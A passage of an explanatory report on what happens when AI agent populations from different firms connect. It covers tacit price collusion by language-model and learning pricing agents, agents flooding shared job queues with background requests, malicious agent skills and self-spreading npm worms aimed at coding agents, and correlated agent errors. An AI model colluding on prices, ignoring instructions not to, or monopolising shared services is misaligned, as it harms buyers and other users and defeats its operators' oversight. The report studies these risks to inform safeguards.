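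Manik and Wang interpret this as an early form of social regulation without human oversight, but their method is too crude to establish that. They counted a post as prompting action if it contained a word such as "use", "run" or "should", and a comment as a warning if it contained one such as "unsafe" or "risky". A harmless tip about software could therefore count as prompting action, and a comment that called an investment risky could count as a warning. They also assume that agents wrote everything on the site, though people may have written or dictated some of it.

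Even genuine warnings may have had little effect. The data do not show whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a comment. There were so few comments that at least 85% of the posts in the data had no reply. An agent that came across a dangerous instruction would therefore usually have found no warning beneath it.

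## Whether joining markets creates or breaks collusion

Some conventions benefit the agents that follow them and harm everyone else. If every supplier's sales agent refuses to sell a crate for less than $20, the suppliers gain at the retailers' expense. In a market, such collusion usually means keeping prices above the competitive level.

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree on prices, for example by message. In *tacit collusion* they exchange no messages, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs. The difference matters because tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions, according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Lamba and Zhuk (2022) conclude in *Pricing with algorithms* that pricing software can keep prices high in a way that standard antitrust law does not seem to cover.

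### How much patience collusion requires

Suppose n sellers with equal costs offer identical goods and together earn a profit of M per period at the high price, so each earns M/n. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on the next period's profit. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next period counts as much as 90 cents now. If everyone keeps to the high price, a seller's present and future profits are worth

(M/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(n(1 − δ))

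A seller that undercuts the others slightly wins every customer and earns almost M, but only for one period. If the others respond with a permanent price war, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is therefore at least as good as undercutting when M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general threshold for two sellers, (D − C)/(D − W). Here D is a seller's profit from undercutting, C is its profit from colluding and W is its profit in a price war. Setting D = M, C = M/n and W = 0 gives the formula above.

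Now suppose three suppliers serve the north of a country and three others serve the south, until a new link lets every retailer's agent buy from all six. The threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83, so suppliers with a δ of 0.75 could collude in the separate regions but not in the joined market. Colluding earns each supplier the same profit as before, because six suppliers divide twice as much, but undercutting the others now wins the customers of both regions.

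But the threshold hardly matters for software that changes prices often. If a firm values profit a year from now 10% less than profit today, and its agent sets a new price every 15 minutes, δ is about 0.999997 per period, high enough to sustain collusion among some 330,000 sellers. Joining two markets would break collusion among such agents only for another reason, such as the agents failing to settle on a price or to notice one another's cuts. In a second model by Keppo and colleagues, the threshold for two sellers of identical goods rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if each notices only half of the other's cuts. It approaches 1 if cuts are almost invisible, as they might be when agents send private quotes.

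### When the same sellers meet in several markets

Connection can also bring the same sellers together in more than one market without merging the markets. In 1990 the economists Bernheim and Whinston argued that this can make collusion easier. *Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion* (2024) explains that meeting in several markets combines the sellers' incentives across those markets, so a seller that cheats in one can face a price war in all of them.

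For example, suppose two large suppliers sell in both regions and a small one sells only in the south. Each region yields a profit of 100 per period at the high price, and δ is 0.6, so a steady profit is worth 2.5 times one period's amount. In the north, each large supplier's half is worth 50 × 2.5 = 125, more than the 100 it could gain by undercutting. In the south, an equal third is worth only 83, so collusion would fail there if the region stood alone.

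But the large suppliers can let the small one have 40 of the southern profit. That share is worth 100 over time, just enough to stop the small supplier from undercutting. Each large supplier keeps 30, worth 75 over time. This is 25 less than it could gain by undercutting in the south, but its surplus of 25 from the north exactly covers the difference. Collusion in the south now requires a δ of 0.6 instead of 0.67.

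The advantage disappears when the firms and markets are identical. If two equal suppliers meet in two equal regions, cheating in both earns twice as much as cheating in one, but the price war also loses twice as much, so the threshold remains 0.5. Multimarket contact helps only when one market has more enforcement power than it needs and another has too little. Pricing agents would also need to link their responses across the two markets. A supplier that runs a separate agent in each region, with no shared memory, could not punish cheating in the south by cutting prices in the north.

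Language models have already shown one kind of collusion that requires at least two markets. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), two firms run by OpenAI models could each sell the same two products, and each firm had lower costs for a different one. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. Competition would also lead to some specialisation, but a complete withdrawal leaves buyers with one seller for each product.

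### Learning algorithms and new partners

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known evidence that software can learn to keep prices high by itself. Their two sellers were programs that used Q-learning, which means they tried out prices and kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each, given both sellers' last prices. After about 1.5 million rounds, or 43 years at one price every 15 minutes, their prices had settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the other cut too, and then both returned to the high price, which the researchers interpreted as punishment.

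Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced that pattern in 1,024 pairs of sellers but dispute the interpretation. Even when they forced one seller to raise its price, the other usually cut its own, so the price cut is not a specific response to cheating. They also calculated each seller's best possible strategy against its partner and found that it would earn 17.5% more on average than the seller's actual strategy. Prices therefore stayed high because the sellers stopped experimenting before they found a better strategy, not because of the threat of punishment. If so, the condition on δ describes these sellers poorly, because it assumes that such a threat keeps prices high.

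The sellers' learned strategies also depended on their partners, as the conventions of agents trained by self-play do. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price (which maximises the sellers' joint profit), pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired sellers from different training runs, the average fell to 0.134. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These sellers had learned different ways of returning to that price after a disturbance.

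In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that collusion broke down when sellers faced unfamiliar partners. It slowly recovered if the sellers kept learning. In Calvano and colleagues' version of this test, collusion took roughly 40,000 rounds to re-emerge, or about 14 months at 15 minutes a round.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to make collusion persist when sellers face new rivals. When each seller could see its own last price but not its rival's, the sellers learned simpler strategies that did not depend on a particular rival. Where those strategies produced high prices, prices stayed high against new rivals. Agents from firms that buy software from the same vendor or follow the same design advice could therefore collude as soon as they meet, even if they trained separately.

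Sellers that choose their software with new opponents in mind may also restore collusion sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), sellers chose among ten combinations of a trained pricing policy and a learning speed, then played a stranger for 10,000 rounds, or about three months. When costs were equal, some stable combinations of choices raised profits about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When one seller's costs were 20% lower, collusion did not last, because that seller had more to gain from competing. Joining two regions with different costs might therefore increase competition, even if sellers in each had colluded before.

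Luo and colleagues also tested language-model sellers that had a record of their earlier games. Sellers that had colluded more in those games tended to keep or restore high prices with new opponents, even after an opponent had exploited them.

### Language models without training in the market

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level in far fewer than a million rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or tell the agents that their rival was an AI system. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and rose further under the prompt that repeated the importance of profit than under the one that pointed out that lower prices sell more.

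The agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues reset the experiment to an earlier round, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that the agent then set substantially higher prices. When they paired agents with different prompts, both still earned more than under competition, and the agent with the more competitive prompt earned the larger share. In a February 2026 repeat of the experiment, the newer GPT-5.2 also set high prices, averaging 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

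Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition. But the result shows that a shared record is enough for agents to coordinate on a price.

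Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, using agents that ran on a small DeepSeek model and had a δ of 0.95. They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all four percentages against the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices that the experiment's demand formula gives for each number of sellers. The last column shows how far the average price had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

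| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

By this measure, three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a price, so their figure is the lowest price any of them charged in the final round, but even that was well above the competitive price. Additional sellers therefore weakened collusion but did not end it. Larger groups probably had trouble finding a price that everyone would keep to, as four sellers needed 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 208 for three. Impatience cannot explain the decline, because the formula for identical goods would allow up to 20 sellers to collude at a δ of 0.95.

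### Mixing models from different developers

Joining two markets often adds different kinds of sellers as well as more of them. Some differences weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets. The average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. A language model and a Q-learning seller never settled on a price. But when a larger model was paired with a smaller one from the same family, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, and the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

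*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is the most systematic test of models from different developers. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The sellers were each developer's cheapest model: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. A score of 0 means that sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means the monopoly profit. All-Claude markets scored 0.79, all-Gemini 0.72, all-DeepSeek 0.24 and all-GPT −0.15. The table compares the scores of mixed markets with the average score of the same models in single-model markets.

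| Models in the market | Score when mixed | Average score when separate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixing did not generally reduce collusion. Lee attributes the pattern mainly to opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting them. Markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher. GPT sellers kept changing their prices, so only 11 of the 100 runs that included them settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

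The seven individual differences are uncertain. None remained statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, though the drop with all four models did in a second test. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of runs. A low score does not always mean buyers were better off. Markets with only GPT sellers had an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price, and scored low because many customers bought nothing. When all four models competed, by contrast, buyers did almost as well as under full competition.

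In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers pulled prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less, took more of the customers and earned more. Gemini seldom responded to being undercut once prices had settled. A regulator looking for the most profitable sellers would therefore have missed the ones that had raised prices.

*Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of firms that were run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash and chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs running on one model. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, by contrast, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers told to avoid collusion charged 1.04, barely above their cost of 1.00 and well below the competitive price. A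 firm would have little reason to add an instruction that reduces its profit so much.

### Laboratory markets and petrol stations

These markets are much simpler than real ones. Demand follows a fixed formula, no new sellers enter, and costs are usually equal. The assumption of equal costs can matter, since unequal costs largely prevented collusion in Luo and colleagues' test. Other simplifications seem less important. Fish and colleagues still found high prices after adding random noise and making demand for the two products unequal. None of these experiments includes buyers that respond strategically, although connection could help buyers too. A retailer's agent that can compare six suppliers might split its orders or reward a supplier that secretly undercuts the others.

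The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how adopting pricing software affected profit margins. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% after both had adopted it, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. Lee reports no rise when only one station had adopted it. Margins did not change at stations without a local competitor. If the software had raised margins just by judging demand better, margins at those stations should have risen too. The increase therefore probably came from how the two programs affected each other.

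That does not prove that the stations' software colluded. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) model pricing algorithms that reach collusive prices even though they have no way to collude, and argue that high prices are not sufficient evidence of collusion without information about the algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether the trial-and-error learning in laboratory studies resembles what happens in such markets. Drivers pay the higher price in either case, but the remedy may differ. If the price depends on how two particular programs have adapted to each other, replacing one of them might lower it, at least for a time.

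The petrol stations also competed in the same places before and after they adopted the software, so they provide little evidence about joining separate markets. The experiments cover only parts of that question. Eschenbaum and colleagues paired sellers with new partners but kept the number of sellers at two. Keppo and colleagues added sellers, and Lee combined different models, but in both studies all the sellers started together and had no earlier habits.

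Researchers could test the effect of joining markets directly by letting two groups of three sellers settle on prices separately, then opening both markets to all six. They would need to compare the result with six sellers that start together, to separate the effect of past habits from the effect of having more sellers. Lee's data suggest that the outcome could depend on when the groups meet. Gemini's high opening price raised prices in mixed markets while the sellers were still adjusting. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. If two groups of such sellers met after settling on different prices, both prices might persist for a while, with the cheaper group taking most of the customers.

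## Shared tools and services as routes and points of failure

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched one another's prices by reading a public listings board, without exchanging messages. Any tool that two agent populations share can connect them in a similar way.

For example, the retailer's agents and those of an unrelated pharmacy chain might book lorries through the same freight company. The two firms have no contract or other link with each other. If the pharmacy's agents start checking for free lorries every second, the retailer's bookings slow down, and its agents may respond by checking more often too. The retailer's logs show only its own requests and the late replies, so only the freight company could see that the two populations are affecting each other. Overlaps like this become more common as tool owners adopt the Model Context Protocol.

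### Interfaces built for different users

A service may depend on user habits that its designers never wrote down. Suppose the freight company lets customers hold a lorry for ten minutes while they decide. People usually hold one at a time. Agents that compare every option before choosing might hold all forty lorries at once, so the fleet would look fully booked while it stood in the yard. No agent would have broken a rule, because the company had never needed to limit how many lorries a customer could hold.

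Anthropic saw something similar when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. The acceptance rate was

117 / 2,400,000 ≈ 0.005%

or about one in 20,500. A single program at that speed sends 108,000 requests an hour, nearly as many as the 120,000 price checks that the retailer's whole system sends in the earlier example.

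A program that keeps asking can collect thousands of refusals for one job, so a 99.995% refusal rate does not mean that 99.995% of the jobs failed. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted if requests had arrived more slowly. If 117 was the limit, the flood of requests wasted effort but did not reduce the number of jobs accepted. In a real service, though, refusing a request also takes some processing time, so a heavy enough flood would leave less time for actual work.

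The agents could have done this without being malicious or confused. If a free place goes to the next request that arrives, an agent's chance of getting it equals its share of all requests. When n agents ask equally often, one that doubles its rate raises its chance from 1/n to 2/(n + 1). With ten agents, its chance rises from 10% to 18%. If all ten double their rates, each agent's chance returns to 10% and the queue has twice the traffic.

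Restraint can therefore work within one population but fail once that population is connected to another. Suppose the retailer has told its agents to request a lorry once a minute. A pharmacy program that makes 30 requests a second will send 1,800 for every one from a retailer agent and win almost every place. The retailer then has to abandon its rule or go without lorries. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. The agents would also have to know that the other users exist.

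Overload is easy to notice, but a format mismatch can do damage while everything appears to run normally. For instance, the supplier might start listing prices per crate while the retailer's agents still read them as prices per item. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) examines what happens after such an error. The researchers altered what teams of agents extracted from attached files, for example by swapping the columns of a table, and compared each run with a clean run of the same task. They made 614 comparisons across 32 tasks and three models.

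In 40.3% of the runs, the agents took a different route and still reached the right answer, typically processing about 1.5 times as much text. In 15.3%, they took much the same steps at about the same cost and got the answer wrong. An operator who watched for unusual activity or high bills would investigate many runs that had recovered and miss these failures. Format checks would often miss them too, because a number in the wrong column is still a valid number. The researchers introduced every error on purpose, so the figures show what can follow an error but not how often errors occur.

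### Contaminated skills

Agents from different firms can also install the same *skills*, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that development teams share. An agent follows a skill's instructions using whatever access it already has. If the retailer and the pharmacy both install a skill for reading freight invoices, whoever controls that skill can influence both firms' agents.

A harmful skill that gets past one marketplace can reach users of others. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Many skills appeared on several marketplaces because the listings pointed to the same GitHub repositories. Seven of these repositories were abandoned and open to takeover. Whoever took them over could have changed 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

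Malicious skills are already common enough for researchers to count them. The security company Koi (2026) audited every skill on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent software OpenClaw, and updated its count in February as the marketplace grew. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) searched much larger collections. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned listings from two marketplaces in July and August.

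| Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.27% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | About 1 in 20 | About 5% |

The shares differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. The two lowest count only skills that a filter flagged and a closer check confirmed, so they leave out whatever the filter missed. The figure from Pandey and colleagues comes from an automated scan and also includes suspicious skills, and they had not finished checking the results by hand.

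A single attacker can also greatly change the share. Koi attributed 335 of its first 341 cases to one campaign, and one actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. An operator therefore can't treat any of these percentages as the risk of installing a skill next month.

Marketplace security checks miss some malicious skills and raise many false alarms. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three marketplaces that already had such checks. Holzbauer and colleagues report that marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When they compared 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding GitHub projects, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

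That result doesn't show that Koi's count was inflated, because the comparison required a GitHub project and ClawHub hosts its skills itself. A skill could also match its project perfectly if someone had built the whole project to deceive. But operators who rejected everything a scanner flagged would lose many useful skills, which gives them a strong incentive to ignore the scanner.

Even a harmless skill can let an agent do more than its user expects. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half the skills could run commands on the user's computer and that 13% could access credentials. Developers can list the tools a skill uses, but the list only lets the agent use those tools without asking permission. It doesn't block any others. Of 6,061 skills with a readable description, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Most of these skills therefore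 have no list that the retailer could use to decide what to allow.

### Packages that infect other packages

The skills in Koi's audit harmed whoever installed them but did not copy themselves into other skills. By contrast, the Shai-Hulud worm copies itself into other software packages on npm, the main registry for the programming language JavaScript. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported that the first outbreak, in September 2025, compromised over 500 packages. According to Datadog Security Labs, a second version in November compromised 796 packages and stole data from at least 500 GitHub users.

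The November outbreak also spread to the Java ecosystem through an automated service that rebuilds npm packages for Java developers and publishes them on the registry Maven Central. GitLab's *GMS-2025-800* (2025) records that this service copied an infected release of the package posthog-node into Maven Central on 25 November. The package's makers had not published the Java version (The Hacker News, 2025), so an infected package could have appeared there under their product's name even if they had secured their own Java releases. Maven Central had removed the copies by late that evening, and the security firm Socket found no other infected Java package.

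Like the consultant's line into Davis-Besse, the copying service was built for a useful purpose but unintentionally carried a worm. It is also the clearest documented case of one ecosystem passing on something harmful that another had accepted, though the worm did not then spread among Java packages.

ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, was much faster. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 infected packages, in 2,212 versions, between 09:35 and 13:20 UTC on 4 August 2026. On average, the number of infected packages doubled about every 26 minutes, close to the early pace of Code Red. But growth came in bursts, because reaching one organisation could expose everything it published. One company published 141 of the infected packages. ChainDrop also targeted AI coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

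The total is uncertain. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory issued two days later, reports over 1,300 package versions with 2 billion combined monthly downloads. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* notes that reports ranged from about 400 to over 2,200 packages and that nobody had published a complete verified list. The highest figure is probably a count of versions rather than packages, since it matches Likhith's count of versions. The download figures show how widely developers use these packages, not how many people installed an infected version.

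In October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such worms as having gone from novel to ordinary within a year. Coding agents constantly install packages, and often no person checks what they install. Agents at two firms could therefore install the same infected package on the same morning, hours before anyone at either firm learns of the infection.

How an ecosystem shares an item affects how hard the item is to remove. If several marketplaces point to one repository, a harmful change reaches all their users, but so does a correction. If each marketplace keeps its own copy, a harmful change at the source may never reach the copies, but removing an item that was already harmful means finding and deleting every copy. CISA therefore advised organisations to search for stored versions of infected packages. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that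 platforms removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, but delisting a skill doesn't by itself delete the copies that users have already installed.

### When many agents choose alike

Shared tools are most fragile when all their users do the same thing at once. Anthropic attributes much of this danger to agents that run on the same model and face similar situations. In one case, 18 out of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents told to build something impressive ran into similar failures, and over half chose one of two kinds of program even though they could talk to one another. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all stopped cooperating at the same time.

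Similarity between agents doesn't necessarily make errors more frequent, but it makes them coincide. Suppose each of the retailer's 100 purchasing agents books the wrong lorry on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, the freight company deals with about one wrong booking a day. If the agents are identical and all err together, it deals with none on 99 days out of 100 and with 100 on the remaining day. The average is the same, but the company may be able to handle one wrong booking a day and not 100 at once.

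Similarity also limits what a firm gains by asking more agents. If n agents estimate next month's demand and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 100 agents and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is only about 9. If the retailer pools its estimates with 100 of the supplier's agents that make the same kinds of error, the figure rises to just 9.6. If the two firms' errors are unrelated to each other, it doubles to 18.3, and if the correlation between the firms is 0.05, it is 12.6. So the benefit of connecting the two populations depends on how different their errors really are.

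Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* is the best test so far of whether using different models provides the missing variety. In its hiring experiment, a bias persisted after its source was gone.

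The study gave panels of agents three tasks: reviewing computer code, rating job applicants and reviewing scientific papers. Over five rounds, each agent scored the work and learned what the others thought. It measured whether the scores moved closer together (conformity), whether their average moved towards an end of the scale (polarisation) and whether that average changed less from round to round (inertia). All three generally increased. In most set-ups, the variance between agents' scores fell by half or more.

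These measures alone don't show that anything went wrong. A panel approaching the right answer would also agree more and change its mind less. In the coding task, an agent rewrote the code after each round of comments, so the scores could have risen because the code improved.

The security flaws are stronger evidence, because a separate program searched the code for them. Discussion reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to 50%, but certain flaws became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use, and several of these were the same across models. An attacker who learned to exploit one of them could try the same attack on many firms, even if their code had no common source. The test somewhat exaggerates the danger, because its programming tasks came from a collection designed to provoke security flaws.

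The researchers then mixed models in 16 set-ups, for instance with one model writing the code and another reviewing it. Particular flaws still grew, bias still spread through the hiring panels, and the gap between favoured and disfavoured research fields still widened. Running the same model again with different random choices did not help either. In terms of the formula, the correlation between models from different developers is apparently well above zero for these errors. The study shows that mixing did not remove the problem, but not that it had no effect. All its panels followed a centrally organised design, and nobody has repeated the test with agents from firms that had developed separately.

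Communication itself can reduce variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the estimated number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups in which every agent could talk to every other also converged sooner. Two populations may therefore be most varied when they first connect and become more alike as they exchange messages.

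That need not happen if agents have a reason to differ. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and an arbiter accepted only flaws that were real and new. They built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and agents searching separately had found only 12 of these. The separate agents did much less work and were told where to look, and in the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Still, the group's members divided the work even though they all ran on the same model. The agents that built so many similar programs could also communicate, but nobody rejected their duplicates. Whether connected populations stay different may therefore depend partly on whether their operators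 reward work that others haven't already done.

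## How connections can be opened, limited and closed

Operators could avoid most of these problems by keeping their agent populations apart, but they would also lose whatever the connection was for.

### The case for connecting

Tomašev and colleagues want to insulate agent markets from the rest of the economy, but they call a fully sealed market useless because agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They expect connected agents to specialise. Suppose a retailer and its supplier each need one sales forecast and one delivery plan a day. The retailer's agents take 1 hour for a forecast and 4 for a plan, while the supplier's take 6 and 5. Working alone, the retailer's agents need 5 hours and the supplier's need 11. If the retailer's agents make both forecasts and the supplier's make both plans, the retailer's agents need 2 hours and the supplier's need 10. Both firms save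 time, even though the supplier's agents are slower at both tasks. But the supplier saves only one hour, so it would lose time if checking the retailer's forecast took longer than that.

Trade between agents has partly begun. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Connection can also improve defences. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. This is evidence for exchanging warnings between organisations, which requires a much narrower link than fully merging their agents.

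Most of the benefits of connecting agents are still to come. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, even internally. This delay gives operators time to build safeguards, which Reid and colleagues expect to be much cheaper now than after large agent populations depend on the connections.

### Trial contact before a full connection

Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed test environment with few agents and a limited set of actions, then gradually adding more of both. Two firms can write joint tests into their contract. A firm that doesn't yet know its partners can simulate them, but the results depend on its guesses about how those partners behave.

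A small trial can easily look safer than the full connection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, gives a simple version of the reproduction number for agents:

R = kp

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader both follows an instruction in it and passes it on. On a board that everyone reads, k is the number of agents minus one. If p is 10%, a trial with five agents has an R of 0.4, and a harmful instruction will probably die out. With 50 agents on the same board, R is 4.9. The firms should therefore measure p in the trial, then multiply it by the number of agents that will read each message in the planned system. This estimate will be too low if agents are more likely to believe something they have heard from several others.

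Trials can also miss rare faults. If 1,000 trial exchanges cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%. At the 120,000 requests an hour in the earlier example, that is up to 360 harmful exchanges an hour. Laboratories have run many trials with connected agents, but mostly on populations they built themselves, so the case for staged contact between firms rests largely on inference.

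### Screening newcomers by risk

Firms cannot run a long trial with every outside agent, tool or skill, so they need a quicker way to decide which ones to examine. Biosecurity agencies have the same problem with imported plants. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species* that preventing invasions has a greater long-term net benefit than any other policy. Australia has screened proposed plant imports since 1997 (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009, *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*).

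The Australian Department of Agriculture uses its *Weed Risk Assessment system* to score plants on up to 49 questions about their biology, undesirable traits and history elsewhere. Most answers add or subtract a point. The department accepts plants that score below 1, rejects those that score above 6 and keeps out the rest until it has evaluated them further. A firm could score an outside tool in a similar way, by asking what the tool can access, whether it can run commands and whether it has caused trouble elsewhere.

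Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008), in *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, averaged the results of tests from several countries and regions. The system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of plants that did not invade. An importer cannot work out from these rates alone how likely a rejected plant is to be a weed, because that also depends on how common weeds are among the plants that people propose to import.

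Suppose a firm screens 10,000 outside tools with the same accuracy, flagging 90% of the harmful tools and 30% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for three shares of harmful tools. The lowest and highest shares are those that different studies found for malicious skills on skill marketplaces.

| Share of tools that are harmful | Harmful tools flagged | Harmless tools flagged | Chance that a flagged tool is harmful |
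|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 14 of 16 | 2,995 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 2,940 | 5.8% |
| 11.9% | 1,071 of 1,190 | 2,643 | 29% |

In all three cases, most of the flagged tools are harmless. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) explains that this is how an accurate screen can still predict invasions badly. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment* (Lonsdale, Pheloung and Caley, 2007) confirmed that what a plant's score means depends heavily on the share of weeds among proposed imports, which nobody knows precisely.

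A screen with many false alarms can still be worth using. If 2% of tools are harmful, rejecting everything flagged keeps out 180 harmful tools but also 2,940 harmless ones. The firm gains if the loss from a harmful tool is more than about 16 times the value of a harmless one. A loss that large is plausible for a tool with access to payments but not for one that only converts dates, so the two should have different cut-off scores.

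Economists disagree with some ecologists about whether Australia's system passes this test. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis in which the system became profitable within a decade and would save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. But the review *Weed risk assessment* concludes that such screens are usually too inaccurate when weeds are rare, even after allowing for costs and benefits. Both results could be right for different screens, since the answer depends on what share of the plants are weeds and how much damage each weed does.

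Testing flagged cases again reduces false alarms but lets more harmful cases through. If a second screen had the same accuracy and made unrelated errors, harmless tools rejected would fall from 2,940 to 882, while harmful tools admitted would rise from 20 to 38. In practice, two scanners may well make the same mistakes. Australia's system for assessing weeds is more selective, using a second screen only for plants that the first leaves undecided. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that this reduced the undecided share from 27% to 10%.

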